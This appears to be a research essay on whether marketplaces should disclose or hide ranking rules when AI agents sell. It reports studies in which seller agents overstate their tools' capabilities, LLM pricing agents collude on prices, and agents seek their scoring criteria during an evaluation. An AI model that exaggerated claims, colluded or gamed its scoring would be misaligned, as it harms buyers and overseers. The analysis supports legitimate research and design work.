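In the example, the platform would no longer promote the seller at $6 after the seller tried charging $10. If the seller discovers that its market is patient, it still earns $8. If it discovers an impatient market, the platform will promote it only at $2, which is no better for the seller than selling to the patient 20% at $10. On average it earns $5, compared with $6 if it had never experimented. The trial costs the seller $1 per visitor on the day it runs and an expected $1 on every day that follows.

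The equilibrium can survive sellers who are willing to experiment, but only if the platform commits to withdrawing the $6 offer and sellers believe it will. The platform has to announce this in advance, since an unannounced penalty doesn't deter a first trial. Without that commitment, and with the $6 offer always open, the seller should experiment.

### How much buyers gain

The example also overstates the benefit of secrecy by fixing the promoted price at $6. If the platform can choose a different price for each market, it can tell the seller the truth and promote it at $8 in the patient market and $2 in the impatient one, because those are the lowest prices that match what the seller could earn alone. The average is $5. A seller that doesn't know the share will also accept $5. (The model assumes that a seller indifferent between two prices picks the one better for buyers.) With a well-chosen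 promotion rule, secrecy doesn't lower the average price these buyers pay.

Secrecy can do better than honest disclosure when some buyers drop out as the price rises, as they do in the full model. The gain is modest in one worked case, where Gur and colleagues find that the best policy raises long-run consumer surplus by up to 3.5% compared with honest disclosure. The gain is larger when the possible shares of impatient buyers are far apart, or when the seller's product is clearly better than its rival's. Buyers also lose little when the share is hidden. In a setting close to the worst they considered, the policy still gave buyers nearly 97% of the most they could have had in a single period.

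Competition makes steering harder to hide. Gur and colleagues find that when two sellers both learn and compete on price, confounding both is usually impossible or not worthwhile, though confounding one often helps buyers. A busy agent marketplace could have hundreds of sellers watching their own sales.

### The platform in the model

In the model, the platform's only goal is to maximise consumer surplus. A platform that also earns money from sellers may use the same private knowledge differently. *Information Design of Online Platforms* models a platform that guides buyers' searches while selling targeted advertising. The platform may limit buyers' searches and mix the product that suits them with many that don't, to make sellers compete for prominence.

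Google's reply to this worry is that a search engine depends on repeat visits, so it would lose more than it gained by cheating users. Google says it cut the number of advertisements on mobile phones after its researchers measured how poor advertisements affect users over time, and that greater satisfaction made up for the lost revenue. It concedes that businesses that don't need repeat customers have less reason to behave well. Judging whether platforms that steer without disclosure do put buyers first requires looking at what they have done.

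The platform in the model also hides much less than a supporter of undisclosed steering might want. It publicly commits to a promotion policy before trading begins, and the seller knows how its chance of promotion depends on its price and on the share of impatient buyers. The platform conceals that share, which is a fact about demand, and its individual promotion decisions. It often does best by revealing some information about the share at the start and concealing the rest.

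The secret multiplier that beat seller A is a different case because the platform hid the rule itself. The model doesn't support hiding the rule, since its low prices depend on the seller knowing what the platform will reward. A seller that doesn't know $6 wins promotion has no reason to charge $6.

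## The case for public rules with secret details

In the last example, the seller knew that a price of $6 would win it promotion, but not how many of its buyers were impatient. Supporters of a middle position want platforms to divide their rules in a similar way, publishing their aims, procedures and penalties and withholding only what a manipulator would need. A platform could announce, for example, that a shop caught faking dispatch times loses its listings for a month, without explaining how it checks the times. A post on LSE's blog site similarly argues that platforms can be open about the properties that matter while withholding trade secrets.

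Four designs try to do this. A platform can combine them.

| Design | Public from the start | Kept back | Who learns it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced lottery** | The possible sets of weights and their odds | Which set will apply | Everyone, after the draw |
| **Sealed commitment** | A fingerprint of the exact rule and the date of its release | The rule | Everyone, on that date |
| **Delayed publication** | The aim, the factors and the length of the delay | The exact weights and signals | Everyone, after the delay |
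| **Confidential inspection** | The aim, the factors and the inspector's verdict | The exact rule | Only the inspector, during the inspection |

The case for the lottery rests on a mathematical model of an employer and an employee, and the case for sealing rests on cryptography. Cryptography can show that nobody altered a file, but it can't show that buyers got better offers.

### An announced lottery

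*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. U.S. News, by contrast, published the weights it used to rank American law schools. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

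In the model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks. For a seller, these might be describing products accurately and delivering them reliably. The platform wants both. Each seller finds one task easier, and only the seller knows which.

Suppose effort on the costlier task costs 10% more. If the platform publishes equal weights, every seller works only on its cheaper task, because the reward is the same and the cost is lower. The platform could correct this with a 10% higher weight on the costlier task, if it knew which task that was. It can't find out by publishing two rules and letting sellers choose, because a seller would pick the rule that pays extra for what it already finds cheap. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear rules gets both kinds of seller to work on both tasks. (A rule is linear if each extra unit of performance earns a fixed amount.)

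With a lottery, the platform announces two possible sets of weights: 0.9 on descriptions and 0.1 on delivery, or the reverse. It commits to choosing between them at equal odds, and sellers do their work before they learn the result. A seller that neglects delivery risks a draw in which delivery counts for 90% of its score, so a seller that dislikes risk will work on both tasks.

Let H and L be the higher and lower weights, λ the cost of the costlier task relative to the cheaper one, and r the seller's aversion to risk. If the seller works on both tasks, the model gives:

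gap between the two efforts = ln[(λH − L) ÷ (H − λL)] ÷ [r(H − L)]

cheaper-task effort + λ × costlier-task effort = (H + L) ÷ (1 + λ)

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 1.1, the results are:

| Aversion to risk (r) | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the costlier task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A seller with r = 0 is risk-neutral, so it cares only about its average reward and values an equal chance of 0.9 or 0.1 the same as a certain 0.5. It puts everything into the cheaper task, as it would under published equal weights. With these numbers, any seller with r below about 0.31 also ignores the costlier task.

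Ederer and colleagues show that the lottery beats every transparent linear scheme if the platform cares enough about balanced effort and at least one of these conditions holds: the seller finds the two tasks almost equally hard; the seller is very averse to risk and the platform measures performance accurately; or the errors in measuring the two tasks are tiny or almost perfectly correlated. In these extreme cases, the platform does almost as well as if it knew which task each seller found easier.

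The lottery loses to a transparent scheme under any of three conditions:

- The platform already knows which task the seller finds cheaper, so it can publish suitable weights.
- The seller is not averse enough to risk to work on both tasks.
- The platform's wish for balance is no stronger than the seller's cost advantage in specialising.

In each case the lottery adds risk, for which the platform has to compensate the seller, and gets too little in return.

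The restriction to linear rules also matters, because a more complicated published rule could do better than the lottery. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge this but set such rules aside because people find them hard to understand. That reason is weaker when the seller is software, and some of these rules are fairly simple. For example, a platform could announce that the lower of a seller's two scores will count for 0.9 and the higher for 0.1. If measurement errors are negligible, a risk-neutral seller with the costs above would then put about 0.23 into each task, without any lottery or secret.

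Ederer and colleagues also consider an employer who picks the weights after seeing the results. The employer would choose the set that pays less, which penalises neglect even more reliably than a random draw. But a platform that sells its own products might choose the weights that put those products first, so it would need a draw it can't influence, such as one based on the numbers in a named national lottery.

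A fair draw of the weights suits a periodic award, such as a badge for the previous quarter's service, better than a live ranking. In a live ranking, sellers could start working out the drawn weights as soon as the platform applied them. The design also only deals with neglect, so it won't stop a seller that can easily fake both scores from doing so.

### How AI agents treat a gamble

The lottery works through risk aversion, so its value in an agent marketplace depends on how AI agents respond to risk. The evidence on this comes from experiments in which AI models chose between gambles and safe options, not from marketplaces.

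In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller guaranteed payment. A risk-neutral model would switch to the guaranteed payment once it reached about 10 tokens, which their method records as roughly 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are closer to neutral because they calculate the expected value and follow it.

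Some models are more cautious when choosing for a person than when choosing for themselves, which matters for agents that sell on someone else's behalf. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a human. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 and 7.76, and GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in both cases.

All four frontier models in that test also became more risk-averse as the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the gamble's average value to avoid the risk. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) found a similar pattern. With prizes of $10, models often treated the choice as a maths problem and picked the higher expected value. With prizes of $1,000 or more, all 29 models that passed the study's checks for competence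 and consistency were risk-averse. However, a model's choices between lotteries did not predict how risky its advice was on realistic dilemmas, so those choices may not predict how it would run a shop either.

A seller can also choose its agent's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when the models had to pick a portfolio in a single token, without reasoning first. They then trained an open model to match preset levels of risk tolerance with high precision. A seller that wants the highest average income could have its agent trained to be risk-neutral.

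Frequent draws weaken the lottery further. Suppose a seller works only on descriptions, and one draw decides whether it earns 90 or 10 for the quarter. Its income averages 50, with a standard deviation of 40. If the platform instead holds 100 independent draws, each deciding a hundredth of the quarter's income, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation falls to 4. The seller then has little reason to insure itself. A lottery meant to discipline AI sellers would need rare draws with high stakes, which would most hurt small firms that can't afford a bad quarter.

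### A sealed commitment

Sealing doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Suppose a platform wants to use an exact rule for three months without showing it to sellers. It writes the rule in a file, adds a long random number, and uses a standard function to turn the result into a short string called a fingerprint, which it publishes on the first day. After three months it publishes the file and the random number, and anyone can run the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

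*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties the fingerprint needs. It must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly produce a different file that matches it. Hiding requires the random number. If a rule consists of two whole-number percentages that add up to 100, only 101 rules are possible, and without the random number a seller's agent could fingerprint all of them and find the match almost instantly.

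Sealing the rule beforehand would have helped seller A, which lost because of a secret 15% boost for seller B. The platform could not have added the boost later and claimed it had always been there. If the boost had been in the sealed file, everyone would have seen it when the platform released the rule.

A seal shows what the file contained, but not that the platform used it. After the release, outsiders can check this by recomputing old rankings if they have the prices and quality scores from the time. Before then, the platform could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each ranking to show that it followed the sealed rule without revealing the rule. The abstract of *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, reproduced by The Living Library) uses "procedural regularity" for decisions made under announced rules that are applied consistently in each case. *Accountability in the Governance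 of Machine Learning*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes a protocol that combines sealed commitments with such proofs so that the public can check that every decision followed the same policy. The policy may still be a bad one, since a platform could consistently apply a rule that always favours its own products.

A platform also has to be able to change its rule when it discovers a new fraud, and it can do this quickly by publishing a new fingerprint with each amendment. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system for recording secret government rules so that nobody can back-date an entry, and a platform could record its amendments in a similar way. But if the platform can amend the rule for any reason, it has committed only to keeping an honest record, so the public part of the rule should state when it may make changes.

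### Delayed publication

A platform can also publish its exact rule once that rule is no longer in use. Similarly, students know the syllabus for a school exam in advance but see the questions only when the exam begins. Ederer and colleagues report that Bevan and Hood (2004) recommended this kind of unpredictability for England's National Health Service, where organisations had gamed published performance indicators.

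Delayed publication lets a seller find out why it lost and complain with evidence. It needs no cryptography, but unless the platform publishes a fingerprint of the rule on the first day, it could alter the rule before releasing it. Publishing too early lets cheats use details that are still in force, but if the platform waits too long, a shop that lost its Christmas sales may not learn why until the following autumn.

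The design works for details that a platform can replace, such as weights, thresholds or a schedule of test purchases. It works badly for signals that stay in use for years, as PageRank did at Google, because publishing last quarter's rule would reveal most of this quarter's. A lottery avoids this problem if each draw is independent, because publishing past draws doesn't help anyone predict the next.

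### Confidential inspection

For details that a platform can never safely publish, an outsider can inspect the rule in confidence. An inspection could have four steps:

1. The platform gives the inspector the exact rule, its earlier versions and a log of past rankings.
2. The inspector checks that the log is genuine. In the system described in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), clients supply fingerprints of their queries so that the company under audit cannot alter its records beforehand. Buyers' agents could do this automatically.
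3. The inspector reruns a sample of past requests and adds new ones that the platform has not seen. Luck and colleagues show why the new ones matter: a provider that knew the test data in advance could pass with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on fresh data.
4. The inspector publishes answers to questions fixed in advance, such as whether the platform's own products receive a boost.

Some inspections may not require the inspector to see the rule. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a method in which an outsider sends a model's owner a test, such as one that checks whether a recommender system censors certain content. The owner returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The outsider learns the model's general structure but not its weights.

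Inspection protects trade secrets, and it can expose self-preferencing while the rule is still in force, which delayed publication can't do. But sellers have to trust the inspector, and a particular seller can't learn from a general verdict why it ranked ninth. Whether a regulator can demand access depends on the law.

### How much to keep secret

Supporters of fully public rules worry that the secret details will override the public rules. A platform could publish its weights for price and quality but reserve the right to make "integrity adjustments" of any size. The published weights would be accurate but almost useless, because the adjustments could move any seller to any position in the ranking.

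A published cap on secret adjustments would prevent this. Seller A's score under the published rule was about 10% higher than seller B's. If the platform could secretly raise or lower any score by at most 4%, it could not put B first. With a 5% cap, it could barely put B first by raising B's score and lowering A's. An inspector could check that the platform respected the cap without publishing the adjustments.

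Supporters of undisclosed steering have the opposite worry, that the details won't stay secret. Sellers' agents can vary their offers and watch how their rank changes, and every rule the platform releases gives them clues about the next one. The public rules also help cheats by showing them which factors are worth faking.

The cap also limits this damage. A seller that fully worked out the secret part could move from the largest penalty to the largest bonus, which under a 4% cap would raise its score by about 8%. But a 4% penalty is too small to stop a serious fraud. To remove a fraudulent shop from the results, the platform would have to use its published penalties and show its evidence, at least to the inspector.

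## Does secrecy stop agents from gaming the ranking?

A seller that learns that delivery time affects its ranking can ship faster, which helps buyers, or merely promise to, which hurts them. A seller that doesn't know this has no reason to do either. Hiding a rule therefore helps buyers only if it prevents more faking than improvement, and only as long as the rule stays hidden.

Most of the theory comes from strategic classification, the study of how people change what they show to a system that accepts or rejects them. Its usual examples are loan and job applications, but a marketplace makes the same kind of decision when it admits a seller or awards a badge. The evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations that don't include AI agents.

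### The price of transparency and the price of opacity

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, define the price of transparency as the designer's error when users know the algorithm and respond to it, divided by the error when they report truthfully. For example, the number of books in a home predicts a child's success at school, but if a school announced that it admitted pupils on this basis, parents would buy books.

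Suppose a platform sorts sellers into four grades, and the amount by which sellers want to overstate their quality varies as much as quality itself and is unrelated to it. By Akyol and colleagues' formulas, the average squared error is about 0.12 of the variance in quality when the algorithm is secret and about 0.36 when it is public. The ratio of the two errors, called the price of transparency, is therefore about 3. It can't fall below 1, because the model assumes that nobody games a secret algorithm.

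*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and lets users try to learn the secret rule from past decisions. It defines the price of opacity as the firm's error when the rule is hidden minus its error when the rule is published. If the price of opacity is positive, the firm should publish the rule.

Suppose a platform wants to give a badge to sellers whose true service score is at least 50, and every seller can fake up to 10 extra points. The platform knows this, so it sets the cutoff at 60. If it publishes the cutoff, sellers with true scores between 50 and 60 fake the points they need to reach it, nobody below 50 can reach it, and the right sellers get the badge.

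If the platform hides the bar, sellers have to guess it. Suppose the bar is 60 and they guess 58. Sellers between 50 and 58 raise their scores to 58 and fail. Sellers between 58 and 60 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. Because of a 2-point error, every deserving seller between 50 and 60 misses out on the badge. A guess of 62 does less harm, because only the sellers between 50 and 52 think the bar is out of reach and give up.

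Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule produces more errors than publishing it (a positive "price of opacity") if hiding it changes the outcome for more than twice as many users as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of users. Hiding it can correct at most those 5%, so if hiding it changes more than 10% of outcomes, it must create more mistakes than it corrects. In their model, every changed outcome is a rejection of someone the published rule would have accepted.

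They tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with simulated applicants who could alter features such as their available credit. Hiding the rule raised the error by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few past decisions to learn from, and by about 4 points even when each had 4,096. Applicants with the fewest examples suffered most, and the hidden rule wrongly refused roughly half of the creditworthy ones.

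This result depends on the firm hiding a rule designed for people who know it. A platform that set its bar at 50 and hid it would make no mistakes if sellers had no idea how to respond. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative. But once sellers discovered the bar, anyone with a true score of 40 could fake a passing score, so the platform would need to know how much sellers had learned. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies users who respond to a weighted average of past rules, and finds that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case limit on the decision-maker's mistakes.

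### Giving up a useful secret

A firm can gain from disclosing a signal it uses, even when disclosure makes that signal uninformative. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, model an employer that wants to hire talented people. The employer considers education, which makes workers more productive, and a trait that is only correlated with talent, such as wearing glasses.

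While the employer keeps the trait secret, talented applicants can rely on it to set them apart, so they invest less in education. If the employer publishes the trait, such as wearing glasses, everybody adopts it and it no longer helps identify talent. Talented applicants then have to study to stand out. If studying is much easier for them than for others, only they study, and the employer can tell them apart. If it is only slightly easier, everybody studies. The employer then can't tell the two types apart, but it still gains if education adds enough to productivity.

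In a marketplace, fast delivery might correspond to education and polished product photographs to glasses. If the platform published that it uses photographs, they would become worthless as a signal, and good sellers would be pushed to compete on delivery. Sellers might not welcome this. In most cases where the employer in Wang and colleagues' model prefers to publish, applicants prefer secrecy because publication makes them spend more. Both can gain from publication when education is moderately expensive.

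The comparison assumes that applicants can't find the secret trait because there are too many possible traits to test. If every seller's agent could find it by testing, the platform would lose the signal whether or not it published the trait. If only some could, the signal would pick out sellers with money for testing instead of good sellers.

### Telling sellers part of the rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that partly disclosing a rule can work better than publishing it in full or keeping it secret. In one of the paper's examples, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and anyone at 1.9 or above is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score by any amount costs that amount. The firm's bar is 2. If the firm publishes the bar, everyone above 1 raises their score to reach it, so the firm wrongly accepts everyone between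 1 and 1.9 and classifies only 55% of people correctly.

Now suppose the firm truthfully announces that the bar is either 1.8 or 2, and people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Someone below 1.8 who decides to fake will stop at 1.8, because going on to 2 costs another 0.2 and adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. Someone already above 1.8 will go on to 2 only if doing so costs less than 0.1, which means starting above 1.9. Only qualified people reach 2, and the firm makes no mistakes.

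However, secrecy works only if people believe something that is probably false. Everyone who stopped at 1.8 gets rejected, and if a few of them compared results, they would discover the bar. In a market that runs every day, the secret might last less than a day.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies people who know the possible rules but not their odds, and who change their behaviour only if doing so would satisfy every rule. Like Bentham's civil-service candidates, they can't safely prepare for just one possible test. The paper finds that the best amount of ambiguity generally lies between full disclosure and no disclosure. But adding possible rules to a given set can never make it easier for a qualified person to be sure of acceptance, and may make it harder. The design also relies on people being extremely cautious. Newer AI models tend to follow the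 average payoff, so a seller's agent might just prepare for the likelier test.

### What it costs to discover a secret

People in these models mostly learn from decisions they happen to see, but a seller's agent can run experiments. Suppose a listing normally comes first in 50% of searches, and a secret boost for the words "same-day dispatch" raises this to 55%. The agent can switch the words on and off at random and count the results. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of trials it needs in each group:

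n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the baseline rate and d is the difference to detect. Each group needs 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,600 searches, or 3,200 in total. The agent then has about an 80% chance of detecting a real boost and a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists.

If each search costs one cent, including the software that reads the results, the test's 3,200 searches cost $32. A person who spent two minutes on each search at $15 an hour would take 107 hours and cost $1,600. The agent can also switch ten features on and off independently during the same searches and estimate the effect of each, at about $3 per feature.

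These figures assume a noisy ranking. If the same search always produces the same order, a single comparison can reveal an effect. Seller A, which had to charge just under $72 to beat the secretly boosted seller B, could find that threshold by testing prices between $60 and $80, halving the range each time. If B kept its own price fixed, A would know the threshold to within a dollar after five tries.

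A platform can make discovery much more expensive by applying a boost rarely or only for certain buyers:

| Secret boost | Searches needed | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points, on every search | 200 | $2 |
| 5 points, on every search | 3,200 | $32 |
| 5 points, on one search in ten, chosen at random | 320,000 | $3,200 |
| 5 points, for one of 20 buyer types, if the agent can pose as each type | about 120,000 | about $1,200 |
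| 5 points, for one of 20 buyer types, if it can't | 1,280,000 | $12,800 |

A boost applied to only one search in ten has an average effect of half a point, a tenth of what it would be if applied to every search. The number of trials needed to detect a boost rises with the square of that reduction, so an agent would need about 100 times as many. An agent that tests 20 buyer types separately also needs a stricter standard of proof, or it would probably detect a boost that doesn't exist in at least one of them. The stricter standard nearly doubles the trials needed for each type.

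Applying a secret boost to fewer searches makes it harder to find, but also reduces how much the platform can steer results. A boost applied to a tenth of searches changes only a tenth as many results as one applied to every search.

Changing the boost makes what an agent has learned about it outdated. If the platform limits each seller to 500 test searches a day, the 3,200-search test takes more than six days. If the boost also changes every week, the seller has less than a day to profit from the result.

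A $32 cost matters less to a seller that trades more. If each extra top placement earns 10 cents, the seller needs 320 of them to recover the cost, which takes 6,400 searches with a 5-percentage-point boost. A large seller might appear in that many searches in a day, but a small one that appears in 20 a day would need 320 days.

Small sellers can pool their data to work out how a secret ranking works. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project in which members of the public donated data to reverse-engineer the company SCHUFA's secret credit score. A firm that supplied agents to a thousand shops could combine their results without asking each shop to submit data, though shops outside its network would still have to guess how the ranking works.

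### A rule that stays hard to game after discovery

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) tested what happens when users tell one another what decisions they received. The users were simulated, 5% of their reports were wrong, and the data concerned house prices, consumer credit and card fraud.

On the card-fraud data, a single hidden rule at first did at least as well as a published random mixture of two rules. Within 100 pooled reports, users had learned the hidden rule well enough to game it, and its accuracy fell below the mixture's. The mixture kept its advantage because the platform randomly chose between the two rules again for each decision, and users already knew both rules and the odds, so they had nothing more to learn.

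Suppose a badge is worth $100 and faking either of two tests costs $60. If the platform always uses the same test, faking it earns the seller $40. If the platform picks a test at random each time, faking one test costs $60 for an expected return of $50, and faking both costs $120 for a return of $100, so the seller does better by not faking at all. Unlike the reward lottery for balancing effort between two tasks, random testing deters even a seller that is indifferent to risk.

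Drawing lots between tests fails when faking is cheap. If each test costs $5 to fake, the seller fakes both and keeps $90. Geary and Gouk found a benefit only when faking had an intermediate cost, where the mixture improved accuracy by up to 8 to 15 percentage points over the best fixed rule, depending on the data. An AI agent can rewrite a product description for almost nothing, so drawing lots between two tests of the wording would achieve little. The tests have to measure something expensive to fake, such as on-time delivery. Drawing lots may also give two identical sellers different results.

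### What sellers' agents do without the rule

Sellers' agents don't always need a controlled trial to game an undisclosed ranking. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), software built on language models rewrote documents to rank higher under an undisclosed ranking function. In a test on past competitions between students, it scored 0.241 on a measure of movement up the ranking, while the students scored −0.107. But its rewrites were less faithful to the original documents than the students' were, scoring 0.623 against 0.788. In *RLRF* (2025), agents trained on a ranker's feedback also promoted their documents more than the students did, but were less faithful to the original content.

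Copying takes even less effort than testing, because a seller can copy the top listing without knowing why it ranks first. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes "mimicking the winner", which researchers have seen among both human and AI authors.

An agent can also practise away from the platform. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) had AI models rewrite Amazon listings to move them up a list of ten products, without seeing buyers' requests. They used publicly available models as stand-ins for a shopping service's hidden ranking system, so a platform's limit on test searches would not have stopped them. Of fifteen handwritten strategies, such as sounding authoritative or adding frequently asked questions, eleven did worse than a one-sentence request to make the listing rank higher.

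Bagga and colleagues then had a model revise the strategies using feedback from four ranking models. The revisions improved results in 63 of 75 combinations of strategy and ranking model. The results were weaker on ranking models that had given no feedback. The best revised strategy moved a listing up by 0.40 of a place with Claude and by only 0.11 with GPT-5.

Much of this was better writing rather than cheating. The ranking models had instructions to mark down manipulative descriptions. When Bagga and colleagues searched for a strategy that would get past these models, one that began with extravagant superlatives ended up as careful, factual prose. The optimiser had found what the rankers penalised, and buyers would have been no worse off. In these tests, though, only one seller at a time rewrote its listing.

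### When every seller has an agent

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) put ten AI agents in the same simulated market, where they competed to sell real software tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram. Tang and colleagues had run every tool beforehand, so they knew which of 360 questions each one could answer.

Each seller's agent saw what its own tool returned, every competitor's description and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get chosen more often. It didn't know the buyers' questions or which claims would pay. (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) similarly gave a seller's model the products' market shares before asking it to improve a description.)

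Tang and colleagues tested five AI models as sellers, which rewrote their tools' descriptions over nineteen rounds. With all five, the descriptions claimed more and more, including data that the tools usually failed to return. Four of the models exaggerated mildly, and buyers' success held up because their agents still chose capable tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike. Buyers' agents then chose the first tool in a shuffled list for 61% to 79% of questions. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, barely better than choosing at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

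All the sellers had the same information, yet the number of claims contradicted by their own evidence differed about tenfold between models. Instructions also mattered. In a shorter rerun with Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers exaggerated only mildly when one added sentence asked them to claim only what their tools returned. A platform can't rely on that sentence being included, because the seller writes the instructions.

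The hidden criterion in this market was the buyers' own judgement, not a formula set by the platform. The experiment therefore shows that sellers can game a criterion they don't know, but not how much worse the gaming would have been if they had known it. Agents also look for hidden criteria outside commerce. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research in which agents that joined an attack during an evaluation most often wanted to learn how they were scored.

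Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform show the seller's description of each tool alongside its own record of what the tool returns. Even a seller who knew exactly how this record was measured would have no easy way to improve it except by fixing the tool. Similarly, a platform has much less reason to keep its scoring secret if it scores the date a parcel arrives rather than the date the seller promised.

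### Which secrets last

A fixed boost with a large effect is the easiest secret for sellers to discover and the most valuable to them. Boosts stay secret longer if they are small, rare, personalised, or changed before a seller can finish testing them. Large sellers and firms that pool data have the resources to find many of these, so secrecy may protect a platform from small cheats while giving big sellers an advantage over honest small ones.

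Secret timing is harder to game than secret criteria. If a platform announces that it will make test purchases but not when, a seller that wants to pass has to serve every buyer properly. An announced random draw works equally well, provided that faking is expensive.

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by adapting the market that Tang and colleagues built. The platform would rank tools by a published rule in some markets and by a fixed hidden rule, a changing hidden rule, or an announced mixture in others. Some markets would score what sellers claim, and others what their tools return. Sellers would have small or large budgets for test searches and could spend money improving their tools. In the original experiment they could change only the words, so it could not have shown that secrecy discourages improvement. Because sellers copy one another, each market would count as a single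 observation, and each version would need many markets.

Buyers' success in the late rounds would matter most, because if the hidden rule beat the published one only at the start, or only against sellers with small budgets, secrecy would have delayed gaming rather than stopped it.

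## Can ranking rules break collusion, and must they be hidden?

Even a ranking that nobody can game fails buyers if the sellers on it have stopped competing on price. A platform can try to restart competition by using the ranking to send more buyers to whichever seller cuts its price. As with the $6 promotion, sellers have to know about this reward to try for it, even though disclosing the rule might let colluders plan around it.

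### How pricing software learns to keep prices high

Most research on the subject uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The evidence therefore comes from simulations of much simpler software than today's AI agents. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices that all the sellers charged in the last round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random. After each round it updates one entry:

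new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α sets how fast new results replace old ones. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar earned next round. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the program's old estimate for a price is 6. If the program earns 0.35 at that price this round and its best estimate for the next round is 6.2, its estimate for that price rises slightly, to about 6.04.

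Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello found in 2020 that such programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price. They can also learn to punish price cuts. If one program cuts its price, the other does too, and the first gains nothing. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) reports a similar simulation with two sellers. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was 1.93. The programs settled at 1.68 on average, nearly halfway between the two. When buyers cared less about the differences between the products, the programs settled about 80% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price.

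*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that AI agents in a simulated market reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. One prompt led the agents to write more about sustaining price levels and reacting to competitors, while another led them to write more about undercutting and trying new prices.

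There is less evidence from real markets, and it concerns older software. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) cites research on German petrol stations that associates algorithmic pricing with higher markups. The association could have another cause, such as stations buying the software in places where margins were already rising.

### The sceptics' reply

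*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that pricing programs collude only if somebody has coordinated their settings. It treats the choice of settings as a game in which each designer picks the most profitable ones. Programs set up this way price close to the competitive level. On this view, the "tacit" collusion in the simulations is really explicit collusion between the people who set up the programs.

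The amount of random exploration by the pricing programs is another reason for doubt. In the main simulation by Johnson and colleagues, each program still picks a random price more than a third of the time after 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its price every hour would take over eleven years to complete that many rounds. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the simulator would have to resemble the real market.

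Language-model agents can collude without first trying random prices for years, but their collusion can also be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two matched, patient agents kept prices high, and that differences between the agents generally weakened their collusion. Differences in model size were an exception, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow it. The agents also responded to a simple instruction to avoid collusion, whereas the written ban in the governance-graph experiment had no reliable effect.

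The sceptics' argument is less reassuring if one company supplies everyone's settings. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people build pricing algorithms on a dashboard and compete with them. The dashboard could include features found in commercial tools, such as warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these features raised market prices, because people chose higher starting prices and more cooperative algorithms. A platform that gives its sellers such a tool could therefore raise the prices that it later uses its ranking to lower.

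Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports simulations and Amazon data consistent with lower prices where search costs and algorithm use are both high. A platform often won't know whether its sellers are colluding, so a ranking rule has to do little harm when they aren't.

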